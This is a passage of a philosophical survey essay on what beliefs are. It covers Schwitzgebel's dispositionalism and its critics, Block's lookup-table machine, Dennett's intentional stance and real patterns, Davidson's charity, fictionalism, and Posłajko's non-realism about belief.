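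The objection defeats any attempt to translate beliefs into behaviour one at a time. Beliefs could still be dispositions, because a disposition can depend on what else is true of a person. The objection also leaves room to define beliefs and desires together.

Hilary Putnam's objection, published in 1963, was originally about pain. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince, groan or cry out. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends behaviourists by arguing that they claimed only that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, and that few of them thought everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. Super-spartans who admit to their pain when asked satisfy this condition. Putnam also had a harder case, in which people will not even admit to their pain. The behaviourist can say that they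 would admit to it if they stopped wanting to hide it, but that condition mentions a desire, which brings back Chisholm's problem.

The closest parallel for belief is Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs about the weather and hope for sunshine but are by nature unable to act on these beliefs and hopes. If such creatures are possible, belief doesn't require a readiness for outward behaviour.

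Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it is not *sufficient* either. He imagines a machine that converses by typing. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation that takes up to an hour and kept those in which one party answers sensibly throughout. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with the whole exchange so far and prints the reply that comes next. Nobody could build this machine, because even if people had a choice of only ten remarks at each of a hundred turns, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the idea be coherent.

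If we ask the machine when the train leaves, it prints "ten past nine". If we ask whether a passenger on that train could make a meeting at ten, it prints "yes, just about". Each answer is the next line of a stored script, so the machine doesn't work out the second from the first. Block concludes that the machine isn't intelligent even though its conversation is faultless, and that intelligence therefore depends on how a system produces its behaviour. If he is right, the machine doesn't believe anything about trains either, which counts against every view on which outward dispositions are enough for belief, including one that defines beliefs and desires together.

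Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but traces the defect to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Typing is a small part of behaviour, and the machine never has to get to a station, but Block could imagine a robot with a vastly larger table that covers movements too. To resist that case, a behaviourist would have to find something the robot does or would do differently from a person, and Block stipulates that there is no such difference.

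### Plaid dungarees

Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism is "liberal" in what it counts as a disposition. His example, in the 2025 issue of Studia Semiotyczne on Posłajko's book, is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. A person who believes this has *behavioural* dispositions to say so if asked and to refuse to wear them. She also has a *phenomenal* disposition, one to have a certain conscious experience, which here is feeling revolted when she sees a pair. And she has *cognitive* dispositions to enter further mental states, such as a lower opinion of a friend who wears plaid dungarees.

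Together these dispositions form a stereotype, which Schwitzgebel defines as the cluster of properties we are apt to associate with something. The stereotype of a tiger, for example, includes stripes and four legs. A stereotype can exist even if nobody has thought of it before, so there is one for believing that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, and we can use our ordinary understanding of psychology to work out roughly what to expect of someone who believes it. According to Schwitzgebel, to believe something is to match its stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and how close the match has to be depends partly on the purpose of the conversation. A child might memorise that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 without having any idea who the Pilgrims were. She believes it well enough for a quiz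 on dates, but in other conversations we might hesitate to say that she believes it.

The dispositions hold only if all else is equal. Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and won't offer any to a thirsty guest. His silence doesn't count against his having the belief, nor would it if speaking would set off a bomb. One worry is that a theorist could explain away any failure like this. Schwitzgebel's rough test is whether the person also departs from the stereotype for that belief in other ways. Joe would go back to acting like a believer in the beer as soon as the guest left, whereas someone who sincerely denied having any would probably depart from the stereotype in many other ways. Schwitzgebel admits that this only restates what "all else being equal" means, but says that generalisations about rivers and rush-hour traffic have the same kind of exceptions and are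 still useful.

This version of dispositionalism handles the first two objections well, because super-spartans and weather watchers have the right experiences and good excuses for not showing them. Schwitzgebel's answer to Chisholm's circle in 2000 was that he didn't want to replace talk of belief with some other kind of talk, so he could freely mention other beliefs and desires. By 2025 he was more ambitious, saying that ideally we could eliminate all the terms for cognitive dispositions at once by Ramsification.

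Ramsification is named after Frank Ramsey, who gave us the chicken and the caterpillars, and David Lewis applied it to mental terms in 1972. It starts with a theory that uses the terms we want to define. A toy theory of Ruth might consist of three statements. People who *believe the train leaves at 9:10* are surprised by an empty platform at 9:05. People who *intend to catch it* feel dismay on hearing that it is cancelled. People who do both set off at 8:45. We then replace the two mental terms with variables and say that there are some states that fit:

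People in one state are surprised by an empty platform at 9:05, people in another feel dismay on hearing that the train is cancelled, and people in both states set off at 8:45.

If we call the part after "such that" *T*(*x*, *y*), then Ruth believes that the train leaves at 9:10 if and only if ∃*x*∃*y*(*T*(*x*, *y*) and Ruth is in *x*). This definition isn't circular, because it doesn't contain the words "believe" or "intend". It defines the belief and the intention together, much as a pair of equations determines two unknowns. A realistic theory would need a huge number of statements and variables. Schwitzgebel's plan is to keep the words for feelings and behaviour and replace every cognitive term with a variable.

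### Why stay on the surface

Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism is a form of superficialism. On this view, surface facts *constitute* belief, rather than just reliably accompanying a deeper state that is the real belief. The surface includes conscious experience but not brain states or the fine detail of how a mind processes information.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. Something in an extravert's brain is responsible for these dispositions, but a person with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. He thinks the same is true of believing that dungarees are hideous, or that your children's happiness matters more than their grades.

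Schwitzgebel's first defence is an appeal to intuition. He imagines an alien whose mind has an internal structure as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet, recoils in horror and exclaims something in its own language. It wouldn't buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it would think less of anyone who did. Its inner experiences match those of a human who finds dungarees hideous. Schwitzgebel suggests that most of us would say the alien believes they are hideous, and would deny that a being with our internal structure but none of these dispositions believes this. Intuitions weaken when behaviour and experience don't match, for instance if a creature avoids dungarees but feels inner delight at them, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet.

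The alien shows that believers needn't be built like us, but it is weaker evidence that they need no particular kind of inner state. A reader who imagines the alien recoiling, joking and revising its opinions of people probably also imagines that it has stored something about dungarees and draws on it each time. Block's machine is described as doing nothing of the sort, and most people's intuition is that it has no beliefs. Schwitzgebel can reply that the machine is at best a borderline believer because it has no experiences. To tell whether the intuition depends on the missing stored state or the missing experiences, we would need to consider a being with a full conscious life whose every thought and feeling came from a lookup table. It's doubtful that anyone has reliable intuitions about such a being.

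The second defence is pragmatic. We want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees so that we can choose her birthday present and guess what she privately thinks about a boyfriend who wears them. Her cognitive architecture interests us only as the source of such reactions. If we said that people with one architecture "believe" things and people with another merely "schmelieve" them, we would soon want a third word for what Trina, who believes that dungarees are hideous, has in common with Jordan, who schmelieves it. We would use that third word for new acquaintances, whose inner workings we don't know. Schwitzgebel concludes that what it describes is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

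This is a good argument about everyday life, but psychologists who study memory or reasoning may want a word for the inner state. Schwitzgebel treats the choice as partly terminological. In a comment under his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he says that if representationalists were exactly right about the mind's architecture, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use "belief" their way.

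The last defence of superficialism is against the charge that it is unscientific. Research on the human brain is about how humans are built, but a general account of belief should also cover beings that are built differently, such as aliens or possible conscious machines, so it shouldn't depend on details of human architecture. Personality psychologists work with surface dispositions, and nobody thinks them unscientific for it. This shows that a science of surface patterns is respectable, but not that belief is such a pattern. That depends partly on whether inner representations explain things about belief that the pattern doesn't.

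### Ben and Juliet

Some people have only part of the pattern. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will have to take another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same the following morning. He also forgets that his new route passes the dry cleaner's, and asks his spouse to pick up the cleaning.

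Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence. She argues, sincerely and well, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when other students do, and the bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

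Schwitzgebel thinks that neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right when we ask whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed, or whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent. These are cases of "in-between" belief, much as a man of five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. If we wonder which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality. If a black student asks a friend whether to take Juliet's class, the friend might fairly say that Juliet doesn't believe in it. A lower credence, such as 60%, wouldn't capture this, because Juliet is fully confident of equality in some situations and reacts as if it were false in others. Schwitzgebel says that once we have described all her dispositions, there are no further facts to report.

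Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think there is a plain answer. They hold that Juliet believes what she argues for, because belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence. Gendler attributes her other reactions to "alief", a habitual or automatic response that can conflict with belief. In support of this view, Zimmerman notes that it would be out of place to call someone like Ben ignorant or to try to persuade him by argument. Schwitzgebel replies that Ben might well scold himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. Our reactions to these cases are divided, just as the dispositions are. For example, we praise Juliet for how she weighs the evidence but not for deep egalitarian convictions.

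Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, offer a realist explanation, arguing that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict each other. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could keep all three because he didn't bring them together. On this account, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs in one fragment, which she uses when she speaks and plans, and racist beliefs in another, which guide her quick reactions. A stored belief can also be hard to reach. Someone who can't recall an old friend's name may still pick it out of a list, which suggests that the name is still in memory but hard to retrieve.

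Fragmentation has the advantage of offering a reason why Juliet's dispositions divide where they do. It also suggests experiments, such as changing what someone is attending to and seeing which belief then guides their behavior. A dispositionalist may look for causes too, but describing the pattern doesn't identify any. Lewis was not a representationalist, and several philosophers combine fragments with dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this combination only restates the facts, since without stored beliefs it is unclear what is fragmented.

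As Schwitzgebel acknowledges in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, in-between cases don't refute representationalism, because a representation might play only part of the role of a belief. Representationalism seems to make belief all-or-nothing because of metaphors such as the "belief box", in which a sentence is either present or absent. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he still lists in-between and gradually changing beliefs as a problem for representationalists, along with the question of which of countless near-duplicate beliefs a person has stored. His earlier, more modest view seems right.

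### Socrates and the hemlock

Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that the longer list of dispositions does not weaken Chisholm's objection. Most people who believed that a cup contained hemlock wouldn't drink from it, but Socrates believed this and drank. Schwitzgebel would treat him as an exception to a stereotype, but Moore and Botterill deny that most beliefs have one.

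They sort beliefs by how closely they are tied to common desires. The belief that it is raining usually makes people take an umbrella, because most people want to stay dry. Dispositionalists tend to choose examples like this. The effects of believing that it is 6.30 a.m. vary much more. One person gets up to catch a train and another goes back to sleep, and the effects would be different again at an airport or on a battlefield. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any regular connection with what people want, so its pattern of effects is very thin. Perhaps people who hold it will say so if asked, but only if they wish to be informative. A belief can also move from one group to another. A hiker's belief that the rocks underfoot contain lithium may make no difference to what the hiker does until industry runs short of lithium for batteries.

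Moore and Botterill conclude that Schwitzgebel mistakenly defines belief by the effects it helps to produce. They compare him to someone who defines the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes by various means of transport, and who treats limping as a case where all else is not equal. Journey time depends on speed as well as distance, just as what a person does depends on their other attitudes as well as the belief. In their view, beliefs are stored information, which has no typical effect of its own.

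The Napoleon example is less damaging than it looks, because Moore and Botterill consider only what someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would *say*. They leave out most of the phenomenal and cognitive dispositions that Schwitzgebel added to the list. Such a person would also be surprised by a label in a Paris museum saying that he died in that room. She would infer that he didn't die in France, and she would doubt a biography that said he did.

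The 6.30 example is harder to answer. Schwitzgebel accepts that nobody could complete the list of dispositions, and says that we can extend it as we go. Someone who finds dungarees hideous might put on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor, and he counts her readiness to do so as *part* of the belief. But we know that this readiness belongs on the list only because we start from the content of the belief, add the desire, and work out what would make sense for her to do, which is how Moore and Botterill say beliefs operate. The stereotype doesn't explain what unifies the pattern, though it doesn't follow that an inner record with the belief's content produces the dispositions, since we might be using content only to sort people by how they are disposed.

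Owens (2014) offers a version of dispositionalism that does not require a stereotype for each belief. Owens argues that when we describe a person's beliefs, desires and other mental states, we are describing a single overall profile of dispositions. On this view, we should expect the belief that it is 6.30 to have no typical effect by itself. But we can then no longer say very clearly what one belief contributes to the profile, which is what we wanted to know about Ruth and the train.

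### How much the cognitive dispositions concede

The cognitive dispositions rescue the view from several objections, so it matters whether a dispositionalist is entitled to them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think not. Schwitzgebel accepts that a person who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to conclude that there is beer in the house. But drawing a conclusion, they argue, is a causal process in which one belief produces another. If so, beliefs are the kind of inner cause that realists say they are. (They also deny that a disposition could do this causal work.)

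Schwitzgebel argues in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* that representationalists face a dilemma. If they say that a person has a stored representation whenever she has the right dispositions, they agree with him and are using misleading language. If they instead make specific claims about how the mind stores and retrieves contents, those claims could easily turn out false, and they have little to do with why we care what people believe.

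Ramsification offers a position between these two. It defines Ruth's belief as one of several states that fit a network, and the toy definition above includes the claim that *there are* such states. This is close to functionalism, on which a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* quotes Sydney Shoemaker's description of functionalism as the doctrine that mental terms are "in principle, eliminable in a certain way". Many functionalists are realists in the narrow sense. They think that something in Ruth occupies the role, combines with her other states and helps produce what she does, though it needn't resemble a sentence. Schwitzgebel intends his placeholders only to mark positions in a pattern of behaviour and experience, with no commitment about what fills them.

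Whether Schwitzgebel's superficialism survives depends on what it is to draw a conclusion. Ruth believes that her train leaves at 9:10 and that the journey takes forty minutes, and she concludes that she will arrive at 9:50. We normally mean that she got the third belief *from* the other two. Imagine a conscious being who has the same thoughts in the same order, and would have had the right ones for any other timetable, but whose thoughts come one by one from an enormous lookup table. If drawing a conclusion requires that one belief come from others, this being never draws any and so lacks the cognitive dispositions that belief involves. Belief then depends on whether a person's states produce one another, which is a fact beneath the surface. If having the right thoughts in the right order is enough, the being is a believer like Ruth and superficialism survives, but "drawing a conclusion"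 no longer has the ordinary meaning that made the view attractive.

The first reading is closer to what we ordinarily mean by inference. On that reading, the dispositionalist concedes the realist's central claim that beliefs are states which interact to produce thoughts and actions. But the dispositionalist need not accept representationalism, because states can interact without being sentences or even separate items in a store. We can't tell from Ruth's arithmetic about trains which kind of states her beliefs are.

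## Interpretationism and fictionalism: belief as a device for prediction

Interpretationists think we can say what Ruth believes without knowing what kind of states produce her behaviour. On their view, she believes that her train leaves at 9:10 if the best rational interpretation of her behaviour includes that belief. The most influential of them, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, spent two decades working out how a belief could be a device for prediction and still be real.

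### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance, which means predicting the move from the machine's exact physical state and the laws of nature. The player would have to trace the electricity through every component until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. The physical stance is more useful when something has broken, since anyone can use it to predict that a flooded computer won't play.

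From the design stance, the player ignores the hardware and assumes that every part works as designed. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions to work out the machine's move. People take the same stance toward an alarm clock when they predict that it will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to follow like this. The player's best hope was the intentional stance, from which she asks what the most rational move would be, given the rules, the position and the goal of checkmate, and expects the machine to make it. ("Intentional" is a technical term here. It describes states that are about something, as beliefs and desires are.)

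In the procedure Dennett (1981) sets out in *True Believers*, we first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will do what would further its goals if those beliefs were true. As a rule, we should credit it with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Ruth has read the timetable and needs the train, so her husband credits her with knowing when it leaves. Crediting an agent with a false belief requires a special explanation of how the belief arose, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. If the operator has moved the train to 9:02, Ruth is wrong because she correctly remembers what the timetable said and correctly thinks that timetables are usually reliable.

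In 1971 Dennett thought it misplaced to ask whether a chess-playing computer *really* believes anything. A player will make the same predictions whether she speaks of the machine's beliefs or of its "belief-analogues", and she is free to refuse the intentional stance "and accept its checkmates". This view is close to pure instrumentalism about ascribing beliefs.

### Lecterns and thermostats

Ten years later Dennett made the bolder claim that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance. This seems to count too many things as believers. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its "beliefs" to fit, so the stance gives us no new predictions.

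Dennett is more willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats. We might credit one with half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same device would regulate the water level if it were connected to a water tank, so little about it makes its states about heat. Suppose we enable it to see when occupants are shivering, to shop around for fuel, and to use enough geography to infer that it is somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes. Eventually there is practically only one sensible interpretation of its states, which is that they are about the temperature of this room. Dennett thinks there is no particular moment at which the device becomes a believer.

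The example shows that passing a test of behaviour can require a lot of a system's internal structure. Dennett even expects that some version of the idea that brains use a language-like code will prove correct, because a system that had to prepare for every situation separately would soon become unmanageably large. But this argument concerns only what is feasible, and Block's lookup table only has to be conceivable. A robot run by it would still satisfy Dennett's definition.

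### What the Martians miss

A clever engineer can deal with a thermostat without taking the intentional stance. Robert Nozick suggested that vastly superior beings might be able to deal with us in the same way, in which case our beliefs would exist only for observers of limited intelligence. Dennett develops this suggestion by imagining Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles. They foresee every motion of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett argues that they still miss something objective if they don't see that countless other motions would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

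In a second scene, a Martian and an Earthling compete at predicting what will happen. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking someone to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate every turn and near-collision of the drive, and the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

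Dennett concludes that we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but not whether it works. The story supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the pattern consists of *beliefs* rather than being evidence of them, since a realist would also expect the Earthling to predict well.

### How short a description has to be

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes such a pattern real. His simplest example is a rectangle of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the rectangle looks like five black bars. Some dots are the wrong colour. We could transmit the picture by giving the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer), or we could send the rule for the bars and list the exceptions.

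Suppose the rule and the count of wrong dots together take 60 bits. Naming one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, so a plain list of exceptions saves space only up to 83 wrong dots. Numbering every possible set of, say, 90 wrong dots and sending the number of the actual set takes fewer bits.

| Wrong dots | Rule plus a list of exceptions | Rule plus the number of the set | Every dot |
|---|---|---|---|
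| 0 | 60 bits | 60 bits | 900 bits |
| 9 | 150 bits | 130 bits | 900 bits |
| 90 | 960 bits | 478 bits | 900 bits |
| 225 | 2,310 bits | 786 bits | 900 bits |
| 450 | 4,560 bits | 955 bits | 900 bits |

The rule still saves more than a hundred bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but it saves nothing when half are wrong, and by then the bars have disappeared. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Calling one picture "F" and sending only that letter doesn't count as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long.

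His next example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. This rule produces larger shapes, including "gliders" that move across the grid, and in principle someone could assemble them into a computer that plays chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine of the necessary kind would take about 10¹³ cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the next chess move by calculating trillions of cells through many generations. An observer who recognised the pattern as a chess player could instead work out White's best move and predict that. She would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly or stray debris might wreck it, but she would need far less calculation.

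Dennett calls the resulting view of belief "mild realism" and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. He contrasts a centre of gravity with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Both are mathematical points rather than physical objects, but only the centre of gravity helps anyone describe real forces. Dennett thinks this usefulness is the kind of reality worth asking about.

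Dennett also holds that beliefs cause behaviour. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its effect depends much more on whether passers-by understand it than on its colour or lettering. In Dennett's view, anyone who finds a regularity like this has found a causal power. This notion of cause is looser than the belief realist's because it doesn't require a separate state in each passer-by's head.

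The example of the dots makes the idea precise, but it relies on agreement about what counts as a dot, and nobody has a comparable inventory of human behaviour. Talk of belief surely shortens the description of what people do, but how much it shortens it, and whether some rival description would do better, remains a matter of judgement.

### Davidson's charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson approached belief through language. His 1973 paper *Radical Interpretation* is about how someone could understand a speaker without already knowing what he believes or what his words mean. For example, Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. He may mean that it is raining and believe it, or he may mean that it is snowing and be mistaken. The interpreter needs to know what Kurt believes to work out what he means, and vice versa.

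Davidson starts from the principle that we should interpret speakers charitably, as mostly consistent and mostly right by our own standards. In another of his examples, a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl". If her eyesight is good, she probably uses the word differently from us. He thought charity was required for interpretation, because if someone's utterances came out mostly false on every interpretation, we would have no reason to say that he had beliefs at all.

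Charity of this sort is less generous to people with false theories than it sounds, because it allows them to be wrong about almost any large question, provided they are right about the small ones. Dennett, who accepts a similar principle, gives the example of the Greek philosopher Democritus. Even if his whole physics was wrong, Democritus still had vast numbers of true beliefs about things like which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

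Davidson was more of a realist than Dennett in two ways. First, he held that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. Ruth may have two good reasons to leave at 8:45, her train and her neighbour's piano practice, and leave because of only one. Second, he compared interpretations that fit a person equally well to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of reporting the same temperature. Dennett thought such interpretations could differ in more than notation. Brown and Jones each have a compact and generally successful interpretation of Ella, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his failure as noise, as Brown does when he wrongly predicts that she will order the lobster. Over a lifetime their records may be equally good, and then nothing further settles which of them described her real beliefs. Such ties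 may be possible, but Dennett had called them "practically negligible" for creatures as complicated as human beings.

### Mistakes in arithmetic and beliefs about beliefs

If we work out what people believe by assuming that they are rational, it is unclear how to do this when they are irrational. Stephen Stich raised this objection in 1981 with the example of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. We easily understand that he has made a mistake, but a perfectly rational agent wouldn't have made it. Stich also doubted that evolution guarantees rationality. An animal that avoids everything resembling a food that once made it ill will often be wrong about what is poisonous, but this caution may help it live longer.

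Dennett replied that the lemonade seller is a case where talk of belief stops being exact. We could say the boy thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he was handing over 13 cents, but each answer commits him to further beliefs that he seems not to have. To explain the slip, we have to move to the design stance and ask how he does subtraction. This is a fair answer about a momentary lapse, but it is less convincing about systematic mistakes, which we often predict quite well by crediting people with a definite false belief. A defender can say that the cautious animal, like Evans's rat, has no real view about poison and is merely playing safe.

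Lynne Rudder Baker's late-1980s article *Instrumental Intentionality* criticizes the attempt to find a position between realism and instrumentalism. If beliefs depend on a stance, it is hard to see how they can also be genuine features of people. The difficulty is most obvious for the person taking the stance. When Ruth's husband predicts her movements, he assumes things about her and wants to know when she will leave, so he already has beliefs and desires. If he has them only because someone else interprets him, that person needs an interpreter too.

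Dennett's answer to the regress is that nobody has to interpret Ruth's husband, because it is enough that the stance *would* work on him. Dennett says that where there are intelligent beings, the patterns are there "whether or not we care to see them". But this answer makes being a believer a fact about the husband, much like a disposition, and leaves little of Dennett's 1971 instrumentalism. By the end of *Real Patterns*, he declines to say whether his view is instrumentalism or realism, because he thinks the view is clearer than either label.

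### Belief talk as a useful fiction

Mental fictionalists keep more of the original instrumentalism. They think talk of beliefs is useful in the way a story or a metaphor is, even if there are no beliefs. For example, people say that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. There is no boot, but the remark is a good way to tell someone where the town is.

Adam Toon defends this position in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). In his view, we understand minds by analogy with public representations such as notebooks and spoken sentences. When Ruth's husband says that she thinks the train leaves at 9:10, he speaks as though she had a note in her head with that time on it. Through this pretence, he conveys something true about how she is likely to behave. Tamás Demeter, another fictionalist, separates the question of whether beliefs are real entities from the question of whether people who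 talk about beliefs are trying to describe such entities. In *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation*, Bruno Mölder defines fictionalism as a claim about the talk. Fictionalists accept that ascriptions of belief are true or false but deny that we make them to represent mental facts.

Toon's proposal is a plausible account of where our picture of the mind comes from. It doesn't establish that the picture is false, since scientists too have begun with metaphors and found that something in nature answered to them. Fictionalists also have to explain why this fiction works so well. The boot is useful because Italy is roughly that shape. If belief talk is useful because people's behaviour has roughly the shape it describes, Dennett would say that this shape is what beliefs are. (Critics add that nobody can pretend without having attitudes to the pretence, which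 is a version of the charge that the view refutes itself.)

### Existing without being real

Krzysztof Posłajko's *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) offers a way to deny that beliefs are real without calling them fictions. Posłajko thinks it is easy to show that something exists. We apply the word "belief" on the basis of what people say and do, and Ruth says and does the right things, so it is true that she has a belief. To address the harder question of whether beliefs are *real*, he uses David Lewis's distinction between natural properties, which mark genuine similarities between things, and arbitrary ones, such as being either a teapot or a Tuesday. Properties can be more or less natural.

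Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, and Hensel, in *Troubles With the Natural-Kind Approach*, both set out Posłajko's three tests for a category, which are whether it groups objectively similar things, whether it figures in causal explanations, and whether we can explain it in more fundamental terms. Posłajko doesn't require a strict definition in those terms, so money passes even though it can't be defined in terms of physics.

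In Posłajko's view, beliefs do badly on all three. People who share a belief may have little else in common. Of two people who think the sea is cold, one may stay on the beach while the other plunges in to show off. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko compares believers to heads of state. Many people are heads of state, but some are figureheads and others near-dictators, and there is nothing surprising to discover about them as a class. Predators, by contrast, seem to share many features besides hunting other animals. On causation, he argues that whatever inner state moves a person to act is neutral between several beliefs with different contents, so the content doesn't cause the action. And every attempt to explain content in terms of information or biological function has run into serious difficulties.

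Posłajko would keep the word "belief" but drop the common-sense assumption that beliefs are inner causes. Ten philosophers replied in a 2025 issue of Studia Semiotyczne. Much of the debate is about whether beliefs support predictions in a way that heads of state do not.

### Whether believers have anything in common

Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, thinks that beliefs obviously exist. A detective who wants a suspect to incriminate himself has to keep track of what the suspect does and doesn't know, and often succeeds. If belief is hard to explain in physical terms, so is money, whose value depends on what people believe and want. Zawidzki suggests two mechanisms that could unify the category. The first is natural selection, which tends to produce creatures that we can predict from the intentional stance. The second is social pressure. A person who says that Cleveland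 is north of Columbus commits herself to saying that Columbus is south of Cleveland, and other people hold her to it. Over time this makes speakers more alike.

Posłajko answers that the role of a believer specifies too little for much to follow from it. Someone who thinks the sea is cold will probably say so if asked, but we can predict little else from that belief. He also suspects that we predict each other mostly through fast, unconscious processes, and that explicit talk of beliefs contributes little.

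The argument from thinness is weaker than it looks. A belief predicts hardly anything on its own, but a body's mass doesn't tell us how it will accelerate either unless we also know the forces on it, and nobody concludes that mass isn't a natural property. Ruth's belief about the 9:10 gives exact predictions when combined with what she wants. Posłajko's suspicion about unconscious processes is more serious, because we may predict each other successfully for reasons that have nothing to do with beliefs. This is an empirical question, and neither side has much evidence about how often people would predict each other correctly without the concept of belief.

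Curry looks for what believers share in their relations to other people. Poisons share no chemical property, but they all harm organisms, and it would be unwise to doubt that they have effects. Similarly, two people who believe that Poland will qualify for the World Cup may have very different brains, but both fit the model their friend Alicja uses to understand them. She can win money by betting on how they will bet if she is right about them, and will probably lose if she is wrong. Curry says witches are different, because accusations of witchcraft have terrible effects but are never true.

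Posłajko concedes that he has no conclusive proof against this proposal, but replies that a description can be true without supporting any interesting generalisation, as "head of state" shows. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why Alicja does better when she is right. The most natural explanation is that she is right about something in her friends that affects what they do.

### Whether the tests are any good

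Hensel objects to the tests themselves. If natural kinds have hidden natures that scientists gradually discover, as philosophers used to say of water and tigers, then realism about belief can't be refuted. Whenever someone shows that nothing in the brain has a feature that beliefs supposedly have, the realist can reply that beliefs are real but lack that feature. Looser accounts call a kind natural if it supports successful generalisations, but by that standard too many kinds are natural. Hensel's example is the choleric personality, which doctors used for well over a thousand years to make predictions that counted as successful at the time. It may even support more predictions than argon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything. Hensel would rather ask, as Paul Churchland did in the 1980s, whether our everyday theory of the mind is approximately true.

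Posłajko answers the first difficulty by saying that a realist must hold that some state both has a content and causes behaviour. On his view, we care about beliefs because we want to know whether there is such a state, and if there isn't, it doesn't matter what else somebody calls a belief. This restriction is sensible, and it makes his dispute with the realist clearer than the language of natural kinds does. He is less convincing when he says that realists have to produce the evidence, so that non-realism wins by default until they do. A lack of evidence that beliefs form a natural kind is a reason to suspend judgement, and becomes a reason for denial only if we would expect to have found the evidence by now.

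Mölder agrees with nearly all of Posłajko's view, but not with his claim that ordinary people are mistaken about belief. One can deny that beliefs are natural properties without claiming anything about what ordinary people think. Mölder also points out that, on Posłajko's view, belief ascriptions are false as long as people mean "inner cause" by "belief", and the same ascriptions become true once people stop meaning that. Posłajko admits that he could drop the claim that ordinary people are mistaken, but says he keeps it to preserve Churchland's thought that we are wrong about our own minds in some important way.

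Mölder's view is a form of interpretationism, on which having a belief depends on interpretation in a way that being a boulder does not. Posłajko asks what this dependence amounts to, which is a new form of Baker's question about Dennett. It could mean only that beliefs are harder to identify than boulders, which nearly everyone accepts. But if it means that interpretation helps to make it true that Ruth believes something, Mölder needs to explain how.

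### What is left of Ruth's belief

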